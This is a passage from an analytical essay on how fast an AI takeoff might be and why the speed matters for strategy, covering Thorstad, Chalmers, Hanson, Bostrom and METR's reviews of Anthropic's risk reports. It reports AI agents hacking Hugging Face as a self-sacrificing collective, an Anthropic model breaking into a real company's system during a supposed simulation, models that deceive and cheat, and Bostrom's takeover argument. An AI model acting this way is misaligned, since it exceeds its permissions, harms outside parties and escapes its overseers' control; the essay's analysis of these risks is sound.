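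The table includes rows that level off because many critics predict an S-shaped curve, in which growth is fast at first and then flattens. Genewein and colleagues accept that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before it reaches infinity. But a ceiling makes little difference to the date of AI++ unless it is near or below the hundredfold mark. In the table, growth that levels off at 1,000 times the human level reaches AI++ only about a year later than growth with no ceiling. A critic who predicts a plateau therefore has to give some idea of how high it is, and Genewein and colleagues consider it unknown at what point frictions will start to slow growth.

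Thorstad's reasons apply to more than his stated target. If good ideas get harder to find and intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power, steady growth could also be very slow. He writes that the first problem may not threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, but does threaten research that aims to go many orders of magnitude beyond it. So he may well also doubt that AI++ will arrive within centuries. To support that doubt, he would have to show that growth will average less than about 1.5% a year for 300 years after human-level AI. His evidence from medicine, farming and computer chips doesn't provide such a figure.

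### The charge of retreat

In Into AI Safety's interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, recorded in October 2025, Thorstad complained that some defenders had responded to his paper by saying they never meant what he attacked. He said they now defend a "weak singularity hypothesis" that drops both accelerating growth and machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In his view, they use the word "weak" to "backpedal" out of earlier claims, and they cite nobody for the definition because nobody used to define the singularity that way. He did not object to anyone making the weaker claim, but called it "an entirely different claim" that needs a separate discussion.

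The word "singularity" is older than this dispute. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. The weak definition describes an event and doesn't include a period of rapid progress, so the precedent is of little help to the people Thorstad was criticising.

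Chalmers's paper helps defenders more, but only against part of the charge. He stipulated timescales of centuries and decades in 2010, well before Thorstad's criticism, and none of his three premises requires growth to accelerate. Thorstad notes that Chalmers modelled the explosion with exponential growth when most authors used something faster. Defenders who now claim only AI++ within centuries are therefore repeating the original argument. Chalmers did write elsewhere in the paper of a "rapid step" to AI++, so readers understandably took him to be promising more. But he never argued for anything less than AI++, so a defender who replaces it with machines somewhat better than people has changed the claim, as Thorstad says.

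One can weaken the claim that AI++ will follow AI within years in two separate ways, by allowing more time or by settling for less intelligence. If machines became twice as capable as the best human within two years of AI and then never improved again, there would have been a period of rapid progress, as the weak hypothesis predicts, but all four conclusions about AI++ would be false. If machines instead improved by 2% a year for 233 years, AI++ would arrive within centuries without any period of rapid progress. So evidence for the weak hypothesis isn't automatically evidence for even the most cautious version of Chalmers's conclusion.

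In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson openly defend the weaker claim. They argue that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong version, has better arguments in its favour and faces weaker objections. If they are right, it deserves attention whether or not anyone held it before. Defenders of the strong claim can reasonably switch to the weaker one, as long as they acknowledge the change.

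In the second half of their case, they also offer evidence and a mathematical model for strong growth, and they conclude that both the strong and weak hypotheses deserve serious attention. Much of the model depends on how useful copies of an AI researcher would be. One reader objected that running two identical systems isn't like hiring two people with different ideas and training, and that a company staffed by copies of one engineer would be a "groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini replied that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less talented ones. If the reader is right, each extra copy adds less than the last, and progress may speed up without continuing to accelerate. That would count against the strong hypothesis but have little effect on the weak one.

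*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar position from the sceptical side. It argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI systems within a short time in ways that matter for safety. This prediction is about speed and doesn't mention AI++.

Thorstad has a better objection to people who weaken the premise but keep the strong conclusion. Some say they don't need an intelligence explosion to worry about human extinction. Later they argue that this century is unusually dangerous but that the risk will fall by four or five orders of magnitude if humanity survives it, because AI will be intelligent enough to remove nearly every danger. Thorstad asks how AI would gain that ability without a singularity. Machines slightly better than the best human scientists might do a great deal of good, but the weak hypothesis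 gives no reason to think they could make civilisation safe for a billion years.

### Scepticism about the effects of AI

The political dispute is often about consequences rather than intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, citing Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describe the possibility that AI turns out to be a "normal technology". Its effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. That would rule out sudden upheaval but not very intelligent machines, since the rules and habits of hospitals, courts and factories could slow their adoption.

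Doubts about how intelligent AI will become also don't settle how large its effects will be. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls to a quarter of its previous level each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So even if the best models stopped improving tomorrow and all four conclusions about AI++ were false, abilities that only a few companies can now afford could become cheap enough for almost anyone.

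Other disputes are only about whether a takeoff has begun. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announcing in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and asks whether AI can yet improve itself without human help. Someone who thinks it can't could still expect a rapid takeoff in 2030.

### What a concession commits a sceptic to

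Sceptics who grant that AI++ will eventually exist can no longer object that no machine could be that intelligent, or that a structural obstacle or defeater will block the way permanently. They therefore can't dismiss a danger that comes from the mere existence of AI++, though they can say that the danger may be a thousand years away.

A sceptic who grants that AI++ will arrive within centuries also accepts an upper limit on the average time between generations of AI. That limit is a forecast about the pace of research, so he can't reject other people's forecasts merely because they are forecasts. He can still deny that a generation will ever take as little as three weeks.

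A sceptic can grant the proportionality thesis without accepting any particular speed of takeoff. Bales and colleagues, who find neither side of the debate fully convincing, think the thesis is less outlandish than it may seem, partly because it doesn't require quick results. A 10% gain in intelligence might take "years of chancy trial and error" to produce a 10% gain in design ability. A defender who has persuaded a critic of the thesis still needs a separate argument that takeoff would take only decades, and another that it would take only years.

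Defenders also can't establish a rapid takeoff from AI to AI++ by combining concessions from different people. Hanson thinks that a new era could double the economy every few months, but his figures are for the economy, not for machine intelligence. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the growth that Hanson considers possible. McDermott allows AI+ but sees little reason to believe in AI++ at all.

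## Why the speed matters for strategy

In his Overcoming Bias post *When Is "Soon"?*, Robin Hanson advised comparing the speeds of two processes. For AI, that means comparing the length of a takeoff with the time people need to test systems, correct mistakes and agree on rules. A ten-year takeoff is fast if that work takes twenty years, and slow if it takes two.

Hanson drew this lesson from a dispute with Chalmers about contracts. He had described conflict between people and AI+ as an ordinary conflict between generations, in which the old want to keep some power and the young want to take over. People already manage such conflicts by law, for example when the old pay the young to look after them or to stay loyal to certain causes. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers said this might fail with AI+ because people might have too little to offer and the machines might have little reason to respect human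 law. Both problems come from "enormous differences in power", which don't exist between old and young people. He added that even humanlike values might not be enough, citing the history of contact between indigenous and invading societies.

Hanson thought such a gap required one machine to pull ahead of the rest, and he asked what would happen if all of civilisation sped up instead, so that the next 300 years brought as much change as the last 100,000. People many generations apart have always differed enormously in power, and the living have never had much reason to obey remote ancestors. Conflict stayed manageable because each generation had roughly as much power as the next. If that remains true, he saw no reason our descendants couldn't manage conflict the same way.

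Whether it remains true depends on how long the transition takes. Suppose again that AI++ means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, that intelligence grows by a steady percentage, and that power grows with it. Over a 25-year human generation, machines become about 1.5 times as intelligent if the transition takes 300 years, but 46 times as intelligent if it takes 30. Hanson is therefore right about a transition that lasts centuries. But Chalmers stipulated that each step after AI takes only decades, and at that pace an enormous gap opens within one human generation, even if no single machine makes a sudden leap.

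Hanson also considered the objection that more generations would be alive at once. He imagined a world that never had an industrial revolution but could preserve brains in plastic and revive a few people from each generation over the next thousand generations. He doubted that these revived ancestors would make conflict unmanageable. That seems right for the society as a whole, but in a world of rapidly improving machines, biological humans would be in the position of the revived ancestors. Each generation of machines might keep its bargains with the next but not with people.

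### How a lead becomes decisive

Nick Bostrom's best-known argument about the dangers of superintelligence depends heavily on speed. He thinks a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Put in steps, with help from the summary in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the argument is:

1. Several projects are developing AI, and one of them is some months ahead.
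2. The takeoff is so short that the leader has a superintelligence while its rivals still have systems near the human level.
3. The superintelligence has "cognitive superpowers", such as an ability to plan, hack and persuade far better than anyone else.
4. It uses these to stop its rivals from catching up. The result is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.
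5. What happens to people then depends on what the superintelligence wants.

Bostrom supports a pessimistic answer to the last point with two further claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off.

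Only Step 2 requires speed. The table shows how far ahead a six-month lead puts the leader, in cases ranging from steady growth to a hundredfold increase.

| Length of the takeoff | Leader's advantage in intelligence |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 100 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 3 years | 2.2 times |
| 30 years | 8% |
| 300 years | 0.8% |

So even some rapid takeoffs leave the leader only modestly ahead. But if growth accelerates, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in intelligence. In the hyperbolic example from the growth models, where intelligence first doubles in two years and becomes infinite after four, a six-month lead initially makes the leader 14% more intelligent than its rival. By the time the leader has improved a hundredfold, it is 13 times as intelligent as its rival.

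Intelligence also has to produce a military or economic advantage before it can affect the balance of power. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra therefore suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. She thinks that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. That would require research several hundred times as fast as today's. If research were ten times as fast, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's rate, a gap that armies have often faced and sometimes overcome.

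Leads between the top companies may also be shorter than six months. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day, although we can't tell from published results what either company hasn't published. With a one-month lead and a three-year takeoff, the leader would be about 14% ahead.

A slow transition also gives everyone else time to respond. Rivals can copy the leader, steal its methods or pool their resources, and governments can step in. A country could still keep a lead for decades, perhaps by controlling the supply of chips, and end up dominant. But that would be a more familiar kind of dominance, and anyone who predicts it has to explain why everyone else would let the lead continue.

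### Thorstad's three hurdles

Thorstad considers a singularity improbable, so he thinks people who worry about human extinction should welcome arguments that don't depend on one. But he points out that anyone making such an argument, unlike Bostrom, has to explain how AI would prevail against many competing powers, how it would do so with less overwhelming abilities, and why anybody should act now.

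Competition protects people only if some of the competitors are on their side. European empires fought each other for centuries, which did little to protect most of the peoples they colonised. Many AI systems might likewise compete with each other and still leave humans with nothing. They might also work together instead of competing. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the culprits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as a swarm of agents that acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. This shows that many agents need not be many independent powers. However, these agents all belonged to one company and were working on one task, so the incident gives little reason to expect systems from rival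 companies to join forces.

It is harder to show that AI would have the abilities needed to destroy humanity. Thorstad discusses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who replaces Bostrom's superpowers with ordinary ones such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad replies that these could cause terrible damage without destroying humanity, and that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. Amodei's own forecast fits this reply. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be appalling but, like a severe recession, far from extinction.

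But AI++ would be as far beyond people if it arrived after 200 years of steady improvement as if it arrived in a week. Thorstad's point therefore works best against predictions of catastrophe from machines only modestly better than people. It is much weaker against someone who expects superintelligence eventually but doesn't say when. That person still has to show that the problem is urgent.

Thorstad gives two reasons for waiting to work on safety. Safety methods designed for today's systems might be useless for later ones, just as methods for the rule-based programs of the 1980s would be useless for neural networks. Later generations will also know more and have more money. Hanson made the same case to AI Impacts in 2019, asking his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that only a sudden takeoff justifies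 work far in advance, because nobody can tell when the last chance to act will come. If AI might appear all at once, at a random time in the next couple of centuries, even a 0.5% chance that it appears next year would be worth preparing for. But he expected progress to come in smaller steps and give plenty of warning.

This is a good argument for waiting until the systems exist, but many of them now do. Amodei accepts much of Hanson's reasoning about the past. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he writes, models could act, deceive and cheat well enough to be worth studying. He runs a company that sells these models, so he has an interest in continuing to build them while others study them. But his point about timing doesn't depend on a rapid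 takeoff, because a slow one could also start in 2027.

### Danger without a rapid takeoff

A slow transition could also be dangerous in its own way. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any single transformative advance in AI. Governments and markets have served people fairly well partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If machines increasingly fill these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

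The losses also reinforce each other. People who lose their wages have less influence as customers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies instead of workers has less to fear from voters, and may then do less to protect wages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, which ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. No machine has to attack anybody for this to happen. Human-level systems would be enough if they were cheap and reliable, so the danger would exist even if all four conclusions about AI++ were false.

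*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies an assumption that these scenarios share, that technology advances without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness, because a process that takes fifty years gives people many chances to interrupt it. Voters could tax the machines, reserve certain jobs for people or give everyone a share of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people would be losing the power to do these things. A general strike, for instance, is a serious threat only while people do the work. So the best time to respond is early, when the losses still look small. A slow transition leaves time to do this but makes the need less obvious.

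Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares make a very different case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. In their view, developers can't specify the goals of the AI systems they train, so a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody intended, and people would be unable to stop it from pursuing them. This claim doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff, and it would be just as alarming if superintelligence took a century to arrive.

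Takeoff speed affects how much people should hope to gain from practicing on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can learn from their mistakes with these systems, but get only one try with the first system able to overpower humanity. A slow takeoff gives engineers longer to study the last safe system. It doesn't by itself make that system more similar to the first dangerous one, because the difference between them depends on the size of the step, not how long it took. If their argument is sound, slower progress helps only to the extent that people use the time to find better methods.

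### What each takeoff leaves time for

The work of preparation has its own speeds, and recent events give some idea of them.

- METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to run its own tests before publishing its evaluation that September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.
- METR's first review of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, came out on 20 October, 97 days after that date.
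- One of Anthropic's models broke into a real company's system in January 2026, during a test that was supposed to be a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the relevant records only in August, about seven months later.
- The European Union took 39 months to get its AI Act from a proposal, in April 2021, into force in August 2024.
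- The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

In the next table, intelligence again grows steadily until it has increased a hundredfold. The figures show how many times more intelligent the machines become between the start and end of each process.

| Process | Takeoff of 6 months | Takeoff of 3 years | Takeoff of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
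| two weeks of outside testing | 1.4 | 1.06 | 1.006 |
| review of a risk report (97 days) | 12 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| discovery of a failure (7 months) | takeoff is over | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| a major law (39 months) | takeoff is over | takeoff is over | 1.65 |
| a global treaty (23 years) | takeoff is over | takeoff is over | 34 |

If takeoff lasts months, people have time for little except short tests, and developers may already have surpassed the systems being tested. Any law or treaty has to be in place before takeoff begins. A takeoff of a few years leaves time to find failures and fix some of them, but a legislature that starts drafting when takeoff begins will probably finish too late. Over thirty years, legislatures can pass a law, see how it works and amend it several times, but a treaty that took as long as the one on nuclear weapons would still come near the end of that period.

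Institutions can move faster than these examples suggest. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face in July, and on 18 August the company announced that it would slow its development. Some international measures are also much easier than a treaty. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

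AI can help with the checking too. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, more than any human staff could have read. But its earlier search, which also relied on AI agents, had missed the records containing the incident. Reading records is also much easier to speed up than winning a vote or persuading a rival government.

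William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also expect this difference to cause problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, along with a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about issues such as new weapons and the moral status of digital minds. At that pace, a law that takes 39 months to pass would be passed only after more than thirty years' worth of change. They accept that people can leave some of these problems for more capable AI to solve later, but recommend preparing now for choices that must be made before such AI is available. Because their concern is the pace of technology, it would apply even if AI++ were still far off.

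### How long a safety margin lasts

Evidence about present systems makes the length of a takeoff a practical matter. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, but they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

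This kind of margin shrinks as models improve. Suppose models have to become twice as intelligent before they could do catastrophic harm. If intelligence grows a hundredfold in 30 years, the margin lasts four and a half years. If that growth takes three years, the margin lasts five months, and if it takes six months, the margin lasts 27 days. Safeguards that were good enough by themselves would not run out in this way, though more capable models might eventually find ways around them.

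Nobody knows how large the margin is. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which it lists as a limitation of its case on misalignment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra concludes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because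 nobody knows whether self-improvement will suddenly take off.

One response is to slow the pace of improvement so that the margin lasts longer, as Amodei proposes. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. An extra year would triple the length of a six-month takeoff and add a third to a three-year one, but it would hardly matter in a thirty-year one.

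In November Amodei added a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by how little this was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level.

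Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, so Häggström's complaint is fair if the aim is to gain a year. At 60 to 90 days each, they add up to 12 to 18 months, about what Amodei hopes for. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models can continue the research during each wait. Since each wait applies to one new model, a company could also reduce the total by training fewer models with larger gains between them. That would be bad for safety, because engineers would have less experience with systems close to the dangerous level.

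### Which decisions depend on the speed

Some choices make sense only for a particular range of speeds. If a takeoff will last months, a small lead could decide who controls the outcome, so each country has strong reasons both to race and to fear its rivals. If it will last decades, racing gains very little, and accepting greater risks to get ahead by six months is a mistake. The right form of inspection also depends on the speed. An annual report may be enough when systems improve slowly. In a three-year takeoff, systems could become almost five times as intelligent in a year, so inspectors would need to work inside the companies all the time, as Amodei proposes and Anthropic has begun to allow.

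Emergency powers and agreements that take effect at a warning sign are also useful mainly if takeoff is too fast for legislatures and diplomats to respond. In a slower takeoff, people could write better rules later, when they know what they are regulating.

The prospect of eventual superintelligence alone justifies fewer decisions. Chalmers's dispute with Hanson shows that the values of AI systems matter at almost any speed. Even if contracts work, people need the machines to value keeping them, so research on how to give AI systems particular values is worthwhile whether there are ten years to do it or two hundred. The same goes for caution about steps that later generations couldn't undo, such as giving AI systems permanent control of an army. But a claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually sets no date, so it can't justify large sacrifices this decade. Those require evidence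 that AI++ might come soon, or that some earlier danger will.

Since nobody knows how fast a takeoff would be, there is a case for preparing for a rapid one. Governments can repeal a law that proves unnecessary, but they can't pass one after the takeoff is over. However, Hanson warned in 2019 that if too many people raise the alarm before the problem is acute, the public may learn to dismiss such warnings as fearmongering even when they are true. This is a reason to prefer preparations that don't depend on widespread fear, such as better measurements and agreements that take effect only when needed.

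Many decisions are worth making at any takeoff speed but become more urgent if takeoff is expected to be fast. Thorstad gives the example of windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits. He thinks that if a singularity is coming, these clauses are among the most important policies in the world and deserve enormous effort now. If growth will be slower, they are still a good idea but less urgent. He also discusses people who consider having their brains preserved in the hope that a superintelligence will restore their minds in digital form. The longer that takes, the more likely it is that the method will fail or that the company storing the brains will go bankrupt. The stakes are higher for a healthy person because some of the procedures are fatal.
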